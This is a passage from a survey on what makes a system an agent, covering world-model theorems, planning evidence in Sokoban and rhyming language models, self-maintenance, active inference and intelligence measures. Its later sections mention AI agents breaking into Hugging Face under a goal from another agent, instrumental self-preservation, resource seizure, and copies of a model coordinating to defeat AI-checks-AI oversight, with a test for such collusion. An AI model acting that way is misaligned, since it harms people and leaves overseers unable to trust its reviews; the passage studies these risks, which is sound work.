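To plan, a system needs a world-model, meaning some idea of what its actions will lead to. Two theorems show that a good enough policy determines such a model, so one can tell that a system has one without looking inside it.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* is about an agent that makes a single decision. It assumes that experimenters know the agent's utility function and that the decision does not change the environment. The experimenters can alter any variable in the environment or hide some of what the agent observes, and they tell the agent what they did. After every such change, the agent's regret, which is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible, must be no more than a fixed amount δ.

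The proof relies on finding the point where the best action switches. Levine illustrates this with an agent that chooses between two treatments. With illustrative numbers, suppose treatment B cures 30% of all patients, while treatment A cures an unknown share *p* of the patients who have a hidden condition and nobody else. The experimenters decide what fraction α of the patients will have the condition, and tell the agent. Treatment A is better when α*p* is greater than 0.3. If an ideal agent switches from B to A when α reaches 0.4, the experimenters can work out that *p* is 0.3/0.4, or 75%, without asking the agent how well A works.

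A less than ideal doctor gives a less exact estimate of *p*. With a regret of up to 0.03, the switch could come anywhere between α = 0.36 and α = 0.44, which would put the estimate between 68% and 83%.

Repeating this with many mixtures of changes reveals which variables affect which, and how strongly, for everything that matters to the agent's utility. The result is exact if the agent always chooses optimally. Otherwise, weak causal links may be missing, and for small regret the error grows in proportion to the regret. The theorem covers "almost all" environments, except those where effects happen to cancel out exactly.

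*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that make many decisions, and varies the goal instead of the environment. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. Goals can chain steps ("go here, then do that") and offer alternatives. The agent's probability of achieving any goal of up to *n* steps must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability.

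The mouse on the icy floor shows how the proof works. Its steps go the intended way 75% of the time, and an observer who doesn't know this could find out by giving the mouse a goal it can meet in two ways. It can start by going left and then, in 100 attempts to step right from the middle square, succeed at most *k* times, or it can start by going right and then succeed more than *k* times in 100 such attempts. When *k* is 60, a capable mouse starts by going right, since more than 60 successes is the likelier result. When *k* is 90, it starts by going left. The first move switches at *k* = 75, which gives an estimate of 75%. The observer only has to watch the first move for each value of *k*, without counting the successes.

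If *P* is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose *P* is one half and the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. The error is then at most 0.1 if the agent does this for goals of up to 101 steps, and at most 0.01 if it does so for goals of up to 10,001 steps. If the agent succeeds only 1% as often as the best possible one, the error is still at most 0.1 when this holds for goals of up to 5,001 steps.

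The theorem does not cover agents that care only about the immediate outcome of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that one can learn nothing about the environment's probabilities from such an agent's policy, even if the agent is optimal. An agent that the theorem does cover may still know very little about rare events, because the bound allows an error that is large relative to a small probability.

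Real agents rarely meet a guarantee that covers every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested agents that don't meet it. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on records of random behaviour in it. Every agent failed completely at some goals. A simpler version of their algorithm still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly as 1/√*n*, where *n* is the length of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

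Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the original theorem's assumptions, that the agent never acts randomly and that it sees everything. Even an agent that randomises its actions must therefore learn how its environment works, though the estimate of the environment is less accurate. Cifuentes also shows that the agent needs to handle far fewer goals than the theorem required.

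The word "contain" in these titles suggests more than the proofs establish. The proofs show that someone who can query a policy enough times could calculate a world-model from its outputs. They do not show how the system represents this information, or whether any part of it corresponds to a model. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, and Levine makes a similar point about the earlier result. A table that lists the right action for every possible goal and history would satisfy the assumptions, and the algorithm would extract an excellent world-model from it, even though the system would only be looking up actions. No one could build such a table for a realistic environment, so a real system must compress the information somehow, and a world-model is one good way to do that. This argument is reasonable, but it is not part of the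 theorem.

The method also takes the agent's goal as given. Levine notes that the same behaviour can fit many combinations of goal and world-model, so someone who knows neither cannot infer both from behaviour without further assumptions. These theorems can therefore help investigators find out what a system has learned about the world, but not what it is trying to do.

### Evidence that trained networks plan

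To show that a network plans, researchers must show that it represents something about its future actions and that this representation affects what it does. They often start with a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activity. But a network may hold information that it never uses. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also point out that a probe could predict what comes next in a model that only ever counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though such counting takes no planning. Researchers therefore also change the internal activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

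In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get them stuck. Its designers had given it no world-model or planning procedure, but the researchers used probes to find plans in its internal activity. They followed how these plans formed, then altered them, which changed the network's behaviour. Its planning resembled a search that works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at the same time. The plans appeared in training around when the network began to benefit from extra time to compute before moving, as one would expect if it was using that time to plan.

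Most of the evidence that language models plan comes from rhyme. A model writes one word at a time, so it could improvise a line and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses this contrast to define planning. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case. Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When they suppressed the internal activity for "rabbit" at the end of the first line, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. However, Lindsey and colleagues' study relied on a few examples from one model that outsiders cannot inspect.

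Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. For each rhyme, they averaged a model's activity at the end of 85 first lines. They then took the difference between two rhymes' averages and added it to the model's activity at a single position near the end of a new first line. Except in the models that were worst at rhyming, the second line ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. The words before the rhyme often changed too. One model's second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

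Hanna and Ameisen are more cautious, counting something inside a model as a plan only if it causes a later word and also shapes the earlier words to fit that word. In one test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and must choose "a" or "an" before it reaches "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models. The two smallest, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The largest, with 14 billion, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Switching off the model's internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Strengthening those features fivefold helped models that had been choosing the wrong article.

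The same models did much less planning for couplets, often settling on a rhyme in advance without preparing for it. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60%. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did.

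Ma and Rui suggest a reason for the disagreement. They tested models from three families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the second line's rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced this activity with activity from a line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the second line switched to the new rhyme 63% of the time, in an experiment with five pairs of prompts and 20 samples of each. The replacement had almost no effect in the other models, which kept using the last word of the first line. Changing the activity at that word, as Maar and colleagues did for many models, may therefore change the word the model has to rhyme with rather than a plan.

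That would not explain all of Maar and colleagues' results. They also took couplets that models had written normally, removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the models to finish the second line. The models chose a word that rhymed with the missing first line more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words in the second line must already have made that rhyme more likely.

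These experiments show that some networks plan ahead, but not that any of these language models is a learned optimizer. Writing towards a rhyme does not require comparing plans against a stored objective, and the reason to rhyme came from the prompt. The Sokoban network is closer to being a learned optimizer, since it seems to search. Larger and newer models may well plan more. Planning increased with size in the Qwen-3 models, and Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage it, because a model trained that way has to continue from its own earlier words. Levine adds that new models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

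### Goals that are hard to locate

Even if networks plan, their goals may be hard to find by looking inside, partly because a goal may be spread over many parts. When Ma and Rui looked for the components that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B, replacing the output of any one of them had no measurable effect. Replacing five together changed the rhyme 46% of the time, nearly three quarters of the effect of replacing all the activity at that point. So it can be possible to find something that is spread over several components. But Ma and Rui knew which rhyme to look for, and a hidden goal might never show up in a single word. For such cases, Hanna and Ameisen propose starting from a more general action, such as a refusal, and tracing what inside the model caused it.

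Different systems may implement the same goal in different ways, and one model may do so from task to task. The Qwen-3 models used one mechanism to choose between "a" and "an" and another for couplets. Dung thinks a good account of agency should allow for this. Children's brains differ from adults' brains, yet both are agents. It would be odd to deny that an AI system was an agent if it worked like a person in every respect except its material. This is a good reason to define goals and plans by what they do in a system rather than by a particular mechanism. That makes inspection harder, though, because there is no single structure to look for. If the description of what a plan does becomes too abstract, even the giant lookup table will fit it.

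An agent's surroundings may also help determine what its goal is. A language-model agent may keep its goal in its instructions or a file of notes, where no one examining its weights would find it. This is easily solved by counting the notes as part of the agent, as Chai and Railton's idea of an architecture allows. A harder problem arises if an investigator finds an internal signal that comes on whenever a red door is in view and makes the network head for it. If "red" and "door" went together in every maze the network has encountered, there may be nothing inside it that settles which of them the signal stands for. Ngo thinks that an agent's goals are made up of its own concepts, and that predicting what it will do requires knowing how those concepts extend to new cases.

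The investigator could show the network a blue door and check whether the signal comes on. Looking inside the network was supposed to make tests under new conditions unnecessary, but this test is much safer because it needs only a picture of a blue door, and the network doesn't have to control anything during it.

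## Agents as systems that maintain themselves, and whether agency depends on the observer

Under every definition so far, someone outside the system helps decide what its goal is, for example by choosing which goals or variables to consider. Some philosophers and biologists think living things have goals without an observer's help. A bacterium that stops taking in food falls apart, so food is good for it whether or not anyone observes it.

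### A bacterium and its norms

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, build a definition on this idea. They take it as common ground that an agent does something by itself according to goals or norms, and they draw three conditions from this:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, without anyone else having to do so.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is a source of activity and does not merely undergo what its surroundings do to it.
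- Normativity: what the system does can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself.

They try the conditions on five cases:

| Case | Individual? | Source of the activity? | Own norm? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell that takes in sugar by passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
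| Kitten that its mother warms | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium that swims towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Their argument for individuality relies on a regress. A table, a pen, a computer and a lamp make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary in this way, that observer would also be an agent and need another observer, and so on without end. The regress can stop only at something that draws its own boundary. A cell does this literally, because its chemistry builds the membrane that holds the chemistry together.

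It is harder to say what makes a system the source of its actions. Spending energy is not enough, since a gliding bird lets the wind do nearly all the work. Statistics about movement do not settle the question either, because someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way for almost the whole descent. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that an agent changes the conditions under which it interacts with its surroundings. The diver did this by using muscles to go from standing on rock to falling through air, even though gravity caused the rest of the descent.

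The full definition requires a network of processes in which each depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network also needs certain outside conditions, and it adjusts its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of its own processes going. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) summarizes the difference from ordinary physics by saying that norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. A bacterium in equilibrium with its surroundings is dead, whereas Flint's ball in the valley can stay in equilibrium at the bottom forever without doing anything, which is why the ball is not an agent.

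A thermostat fails the test, although *Defining Agency* doesn't discuss one. Its parts do not produce or sustain each other, and it would still be a thermostat after a year in a drawer. We can decide only by convention whether the boiler is part of it. It may count as a source of activity because it switches the heating on and off, but the standard of 20 degrees is the householder's, and the householder is the one who gets cold if the thermostat breaks.

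A bacterium needs food because of how it works now, whatever its history. One assembled in a laboratory yesterday would also starve without food. This is a reply to the objection that evolution set the bacterium's goals just as an engineer set the thermostat's.

A better objection is that many creatures act against their own survival. A honeybee dies after stinging, and people give their lives for causes. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms above the level of metabolism. A habit can sustain itself through practice, and a person may act to preserve a way of life as well as a body. This makes the theory more believable but less precise. If habits can supply norms, an agent no longer needs a living body, and the theory needs another reason to exclude software.

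### What the test implies for software

Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only optimizes a function fixed from outside should not serve as a model of agency. That would rule out most systems trained by reinforcement learning.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to language models and conclude that these are not autonomous agents. They would rather call a chatbot a "library-that-talks". A language model lacks individuality because people keep it running and its own activity does not produce or maintain it. It lacks norms of its own because its standards come from a training objective that people chose. They are less strict about whether it is the source of its actions and, like Dung, accept that the software around a model can let it partly steer itself. They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot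 form new memories and relies on photographs and notes to himself.

Some of their evidence is out of date. They write that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but models trained to reason at length now often stop and correct themselves. Their main point still holds, because a model that corrects a sum is applying a standard it got from training and is no worse off if the sum stays wrong.

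In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues that ordinary digital software cannot have motives. Living things use the random motion of their own molecules to produce action, but a digital computer has to suppress that motion so that its bits stay exactly as the program left them. So the physics of the machine does not drive the program's goals, and the same program can run unchanged on another machine. Kiefer finds this reassuring because it suggests that such systems are unlikely to become successful schemers.

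That reassurance is hard to accept. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on ordinary digital computers, and any lack of real motives did not stop them. Kiefer may be right that nothing matters *to* such a system, which would bear on whether it could be wronged, but this would make no difference to the people it harmed.

Software might also eventually pass the 2009 test. If a program earned money, rented its own servers and shut down when it couldn't pay, some events would be good or bad for it in roughly the way they are for a bacterium. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) compares an autonomous software agent on a public blockchain with the three conditions. It addresses the condition about norms only through an economic precondition, presumably that the agent can cover its costs. Solvency is a weak substitute for metabolism, but it is a standard the program could fail to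 meet, and failing would have consequences for it.

A software agent that maintained itself might still do so for a different reason than an organism does. A bacterium looks for food because food keeps it in existence. If instrumental convergence is right, a software agent may keep itself in existence because that helps with some task. An outside observer would see both protecting themselves. The argument for AI risk needs only this behaviour, so self-maintenance is a stronger condition than the argument requires.

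Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, separate the question of what starts an action from that of what draws the system's boundary. In their model, states such as desires change according to their own laws and set targets, and feedback moves the physical system towards those targets. They object that accounts based on an observer's predictions leave out the mechanism. They also distinguish four levels of agency. The first is pursuing a goal, which is at most what a thermostat does. The others are switching goals, generating goals, and being the originator of one's acts, the level usually required in debates about free will.

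*A Matter of Time* (2026) distinguishes systems confined to rules that someone else fixed from systems that can physically rebuild the constraints they work under. It also warns that a theory which protects what is special about life can become vitalism unless it explains how agency could emerge gradually from simpler matter. In *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, Kapelko (2026) sorts familiar instrumental goals into curiosity and "empowerment", which means having many options with predictable results. Gaining resources counts as empowerment, and self-preservation counts as both. Kapelko concedes that the underlying definition has rather weak formal grounds.

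### Active inference

An organism has to keep conditions such as its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Active inference, a theory of perception and action associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, formalizes this by describing a goal as a probability distribution over observations, with high probability for the ones the agent prefers. The agent acts to make those observations likely.

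van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, give the formula. For each plan π, meaning a sequence of future actions, the agent calculates an expected free energy G, and lower is better:

G(π) = −E[ D_KL( q(*s* | *o*, π) ‖ q(*s* | π) ) ] − E[ ln p_C(*o*) ]

Here *o* stands for future observations and *s* for the states of the world that produce them. The agent's predictions are q, its preferred distribution is p_C, and E is an average over the observations it expects. D_KL measures how far apart two distributions are. The first term is therefore the information gain, or how much the agent expects its beliefs to change after it observes. The second term, which the literature calls utility, gives higher scores to plans that lead to preferred observations. The agent picks a plan at random, with probability proportional to e^−G.

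Their worked example is another T-shaped maze, with a reward in one arm, a loss in the other, and a separate spot where a cue shows which is which. The preferences have weights of 3 for a reward, 2 for nothing and 1 for a loss. Here are the scores for an agent that plans a single step, leaving out a small error rate in the original:

| First move | Information gain | Utility | Total (−G) | Probability |
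|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the fork | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Look at the cue | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.39 | 31% |
| Enter the left arm | 0.69 | 0.55 | 1.24 | 27% |
| Enter the right arm | 0.69 | 0.55 | 1.24 | 27% |

Looking at the cue is the best option, but only by a small margin because these preferences are mild. If the cue points left, there is nothing more to learn, and the left arm becomes the best choice, with a utility of ln 3, or about 1.10.

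Setting U(*o*) = ln p_C(*o*) translates such a goal into a utility function, and making p_C(*o*) proportional to e^U(*o*) reverses the translation. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) likewise associates this part of the formula with reward in psychology and utility in economics. According to *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), removing the information-seeking term leaves expected utility.

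With that term in place, the two kinds of agent can behave differently. In a fully visible world, G is the distance between the predicted and the preferred distribution. Suppose a mouse in such a world has a preferred distribution that gives a 90% probability to getting cheese. A plan that gets cheese 90% of the time scores 0, while a plan that always gets cheese scores 0.105, which is worse, so the mouse prefers the plan that gets less cheese. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, prove that active inference maximises reward if the preferred distribution puts all its weight on the best possible paths. Even then, the standard version is sure to act optimally only when it plans one step ahead. A later version, which also takes into account how the agent will choose at each future step, is sure to do so over any finite number of steps.

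A well-known objection to the theory is that if living things try to avoid surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The usual reply uses both terms of the formula. A room without food doesn't match a hungry animal's preferred distribution, so it scores badly on utility. The animal also learns nothing in the dark, so the information gain is zero. In the maze, staying at the fork is equivalent to staying in the dark room, and it ranks last among the options.

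This reply works only because of the preferences someone wrote in. An agent that preferred darkness strongly enough would stay in the dark, and some cave animals do. Kiefer raises a more worrying version, in which a powerful text predictor seizes resources to make sure that it receives only easily predictable inputs. (In polite circles, Kiefer adds, people call this active inference.)

The formula therefore describes a goal without explaining where it comes from. van Oostrum and colleagues assume that the agent is given its preferences. *EcoNet* (2025) uses the same mathematics to manage household energy, with a list of preferences that serves as the thermostat's dial. If a theorist says that a bacterium's preferred observations are those compatible with its survival, active inference fits the self-maintenance view well. But the same formula also fits a heating controller, which fails the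 2009 test. Barandiaran and Almendros see parallels between the two theories but note severe objections to treating them as one.

### Four ways to depend on a frame

Abel and colleagues argue that agency depends on a "reference frame", a set of choices that somebody has to make first. On their view, an organism's agency is not a plain fact about it, even if the organism supplies its own boundary and norms. They start from the 2009 definition, split its condition about norms into having goals and adapting to pursue them, and argue that each of the four resulting properties depends on such a frame.

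An agent's boundary can be drawn in more than one place. Someone who feels their way with a stick can count the stick as part of themselves or as part of the world, an example that goes back to the physicist Niels Bohr. Software allows even more choices. A learning program's boundary might include its whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers.

Abel and colleagues think it better to say that a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall, since the energy came from the ball and its operator, although one could describe falling as something the wall does. They consider a bird the source of its own flapping. For a general test, they turn to Kenton and colleagues, whose method can find an agent with one choice of variables and none with another.

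Deciding which goals count raises the trivial-goal problem again. Any principle researchers use to exclude trivial goals, such as a preference for simple ones, becomes part of the frame.

The question of whether a language model's policy changes during a conversation arises for every system that follows a fixed rule. Such a system is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself must change. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

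Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They do not define a frame mathematically or prove formally that agency depends on one, and they leave both for future work.

The examples support part of the conclusion, that someone has to make choices before asking whether a thing is an agent. But the wall example counts against the further claim that some of these choices are "arbitrary". If it is *better* to describe the wall as passive, then some frames are better than others, and there must be reasons why.

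### Relative in the way that velocity is

Agency could be relative in the way that speed is, without being a matter of opinion. A passenger who walks at 5 kilometres an hour towards the front of a train may be moving at 105 relative to the ground, and both figures are correct.

For this to work, the answer must be definite once someone has stated the frame. Several of the measures above, such as the goal-directedness scores, meet this requirement. There should also be a rule for converting between frames, as one does by adding the speed of the train, and some quantities that are the same in every frame. Nobody has yet supplied such a rule or such quantities for agency in general.

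*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019), one of the papers that Abel and colleagues rely on, shows for a small part of the problem that what theory guarantees about a program can depend on where one draws the boundary between agent and environment. It considers a program with only one possible action, which gives a reward of 1 in half of all situations and 0 in the rest. The program can't distinguish the situations, so it predicts 0.5. If the processing step that makes them indistinguishable belongs to the environment, there is a single situation with a random reward, and the prediction is exactly right. If that step belongs to the program, there are two situations and the prediction is wrong in both. The usual theory guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the first description but only at least −0.5 under the second, which is uninformative because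 rewards never fall below 0. The program's behavior and its average reward of 0.5 are the same under both descriptions.

Abel and colleagues correctly cite this work to show that important quantities change with the boundary. But Jiang then reformulates the theory so that, under suitable assumptions, the guarantee no longer depends on the boundary. In this example, it is 0.5 with either boundary. So if a quantity depends on the frame, that can be a reason to look for a better quantity.

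Dennett would say that agency also differs from velocity in that some frames for it are better than others. In physics, a steadily moving train is as good a frame as the ground. But Dennett argues that some patterns are there to be found, and if he is right, a frame that captures them is better than one that doesn't. A frame in which a rock aims to convince everyone that it is a rock doesn't make the rock's behavior any easier to predict. Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive power as a possible rule for choosing frames. This rule doesn't always single out one frame, but it excludes a great many.

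The regress argument in *Defining Agency* counts against the view that something becomes an agent when another agent treats it as one. It doesn't apply to Abel and colleagues, who hold that agency is relative to a frame. A frame is only a set of choices about description and need not include an observer, just as a satellite has a velocity relative to Mars although no one lives there.

The bacterium is a stronger reply because it comes out as something that maintains itself across a wide range of sensible choices about which processes to look at and over what period, while the thermostat does not. Someone still has to make those choices. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides what counts as the agent changing the terms of an interaction, and they would like a more principled test. Speakers can also decide what the word "agent" means, but once they have, whether some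 systems qualify barely depends on the modeller's choices. One could grade systems by how much those choices matter, but that would require a way to count the possible choices, and the trouble over baselines for optimization power suggests that this would not be easy.

### Where a language model begins and ends

Language models are at the other extreme, because reasonable people draw their boundaries in very different places. Barandiaran and Almendros find it difficult to say whether the system is the text being processed, the mathematical operations that transform it, or the hardware underneath, which works the same way whatever the text is about.

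Jan Kulveit's *The Pando Problem* (2025) is named after a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that share one root system. Each trunk is an individual in the sense that cutting it down leaves the others standing, but the grove can also be seen as a single organism weighing some 6,600 tons. Kulveit thinks AI systems are often more like aspens than like people in this respect. A person's body, mind and motives nearly always go together, so we can say that someone climbed Everest without specifying which of these reached the top.

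The main candidates for "the agent" differ in what holds them together and in what it would take to stop them:

| Boundary | What makes it one thing | What would stop or change it |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | The text so far | Ending the conversation |
| The weights | A single set of numbers, in any number of copies | Retraining, or deleting every copy |
| A character | A recognisable pattern of behaviour | A new prompt or further training, unless another model has learned the character |
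| The model with its tools and notes | The software that runs the loop | Removing its access or editing its notes |
| A team of copies | Shared weights, messages or expectations | Breaking up the coordination, since the rest carry on if one stops |

People who worry that a model might copy itself out of a data centre are usually thinking of its weights, which need not have one set of goals. Kulveit points out that the same weights that produce a helpful character called Claude could also support a sneaky one, whom he names Fraud. Developers could also probably recreate a character fairly well in a different model if they had enough examples of how it behaves. If goals belong to the character, they might survive the deletion of a set of weights, or be lost even if the weights are kept.

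The choice of boundary also affects whether a goal counts as coming from inside or outside the agent. In the Hugging Face case, the goal came from another AI agent. If each running copy is an agent, the others took their goal from outside, as a thermostat does, but if the whole group is the agent, the goal arose within it. The same transcripts fit both descriptions, and people trying to prevent a repeat probably need both to understand how a copy comes to accept such a goal and how the group came to produce it.

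A wider boundary might also include people. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, argues that the self-maintenance approach, unlike theories based on intention, can show that groups and human-machine systems can be autonomous agents. The three conditions do not mention being alive. A company that sells access to a model and spends the income on keeping the model running comes much closer to meeting them than the model alone does.

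Some AI safety plans depend on correctly judging where one agent ends and another begins. For example, developers may have one AI system check another's work, assuming that the two are separate agents whose interests can be set against each other. Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making your hands fence, with a point for every hit. A real fight is hard to produce because whatever controls the right hand knows too much about what the left is about to do. Two copies of a model may be similarly hard to set against each other. They could coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can treat its own inclination as evidence of what the other will do. Different models might also do this if they learned from much the same data.

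Kulveit warns that someone who pictures an AI system as a person may expect steadier goals than a single conversation has, and may also overlook cooperation between systems that look separate. He recommends asking whether a conclusion about safety still holds under other ideas of what the individual is.

Developers can partly test whether two copies of a model act as independent agents. They could have one copy review work containing the same planted errors, attributed in turn to the other copy, to an unrelated model and to a person. If the reviewer reports fewer of the errors when the work is attributed to its copy, then it is a mistake to treat the two as independent in that setting, even if the company's diagram shows them as separate.

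## What intelligence means, and whether it requires agency

Ngo's case for AI risk treats intelligence and agency separately. The first step of the argument is about how well AI systems will think, and the second is about whether they will pursue goals. This separation makes sense only if a system can be intelligent without pursuing goals, but some definitions of intelligence include goals.

### Universal intelligence

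Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for common features. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they summarize these by saying that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range ...". They allow that something with no objective to apply its intelligence to might still be intelligent, but argue that nobody could observe its intelligence and that it would have no practical consequences.

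To test an agent, one has to let it know what its goal is. Building in a goal would limit each agent to one, and explaining a goal works only if the agent has language. Legg and Hutter therefore have every environment send the agent a reward, a number that tells it how well it is doing, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. The total in any environment is at most 1. An agent's universal intelligence is then

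Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent's policy, and μ ranges over all computable environments, roughly those that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

Legg and Hutter base this weighting on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. If an intelligence test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. (*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, from 2025, does not accept this appeal to the razor.)

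A sum over three environments shows the effect. In the first, pressing the left of two buttons earns a reward. In the second, a press earns a reward only if it differs from the previous one. The third is chess. If their shortest programs are 3, 5 and 12 bits long, their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/4,096. A real program for chess would be much longer than 12 bits, so its weight would be much smaller.

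| Agent | Left button | Alternation | Chess | Score | Score on another machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.0781 | 0.0006 |
| Chess program | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0784 | 0.5006 |
| Learns which button pays | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1281 | 0.0010 |
| Also remembers its last press | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1406 | 0.0011 |

Playing chess perfectly adds only 0.0002 to the score. Legg and Hutter welcome this result, and say that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it can only play chess. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) considers the weighting toward simple environments a bias. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but almost the whole score comes from those at or below 100.

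The last column of the table shows a more serious problem. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it. Suppose another machine has a one-bit command for chess but needs 10 and 12 bits for the two button games. The chess program then scores about 450 times as high as the best learner. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that for any single environment, there is a reference machine on which that environment almost completely determines an agent's score.

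Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent's score can depend drastically on the choice of machine. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward, is guaranteed the highest score only if it uses the same machine as the scorer. On a different machine, AIXI may start out nearly certain that departing from some fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. As long as the routine yields enough reward, AIXI never departs from it and so never learns otherwise. Its score can then be arbitrarily close to the minimum. There is also a machine on which doing nothing earns almost the highest possible score.

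One can reply that nobody would choose such a machine. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) replaced the infinite sum with a random sample of programs on a simple machine, and the test gave sensible results, even after small changes to the machine. The paper still calls the dependence on the machine perhaps the measure's most worrying potential problem. Leike and Hutter also consider their bad machines unnatural, but they know of no successful definition of a natural one. The machine is therefore part of what Abel and colleagues would call the reference frame.

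Even with the machine fixed, no program can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition need not be a practical test.

For arguments about AI risk, the definition's reliance on reward matters more than either of these problems. The formula gives a score to anything that turns inputs into outputs, even a rock, since some environments give reward whatever happens. A high score therefore does not require a particular kind of mind, but the formula scores every system as if it were trying to get reward. A machine that cared only about making paperclips, and was superb at it, would do badly in environments that rewarded something else, unless earning that reward helped it make paperclips. So the definition could underrate the very systems that the risk argument is about, those with goals that nobody meant them to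 have.

### Efficient optimization and efficient learning

Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, which means hitting small targets in many different domains while using few resources. The definition builds on his measure of optimization power, which uses the system's own ranking of outcomes, so the paperclip machine's goal doesn't make it any less intelligent. Optimization power ignores effort, so Yudkowsky divides it by the resources used. Trying a thousand random settings of the light switches then counts for less than simply turning them all on. Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid because it took so long and used up so many organisms, even though no engineer can build a butterfly. The "cross-domain" requirement excludes bees, which build only hives, and beavers, which build only dams.

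Like optimization power, though, it requires a known set of preferences and a baseline, so it is hard to apply to systems whose goals are disputed.

In François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the goal belongs to the task rather than to the system. Chollet thinks high skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew, how much experience it had, and how much the test differs from what it practiced.

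In his formal version, an "intelligent system" practises a task and produces a "skill program", which then takes the test alone. A procedure that trains game-playing networks is an intelligent system, while each finished network is only a skill program. (Kenton and colleagues similarly attribute agency to a network together with its training process.) The difficulty of generalising is a fraction:

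difficulty = H(test solution | practice solution) / H(test solution)

H is the length of the shortest program. Suppose the shortest program that can pass the test is 1,000 bits long. If someone who already has the shortest program that performs perfectly during practice needs another 300 bits to produce the test program, the difficulty is 300/1,000, or 0.3. If the practice program passes the test unchanged, the difficulty is zero, and passing is no evidence of intelligence.

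A task includes a scoring rule, and Chollet assumes that the system aims to produce programs that score well. He says he does not try to model why it has this aim. His definition therefore requires a goal for measuring success, but it does not require the system to have any goals outside the task.
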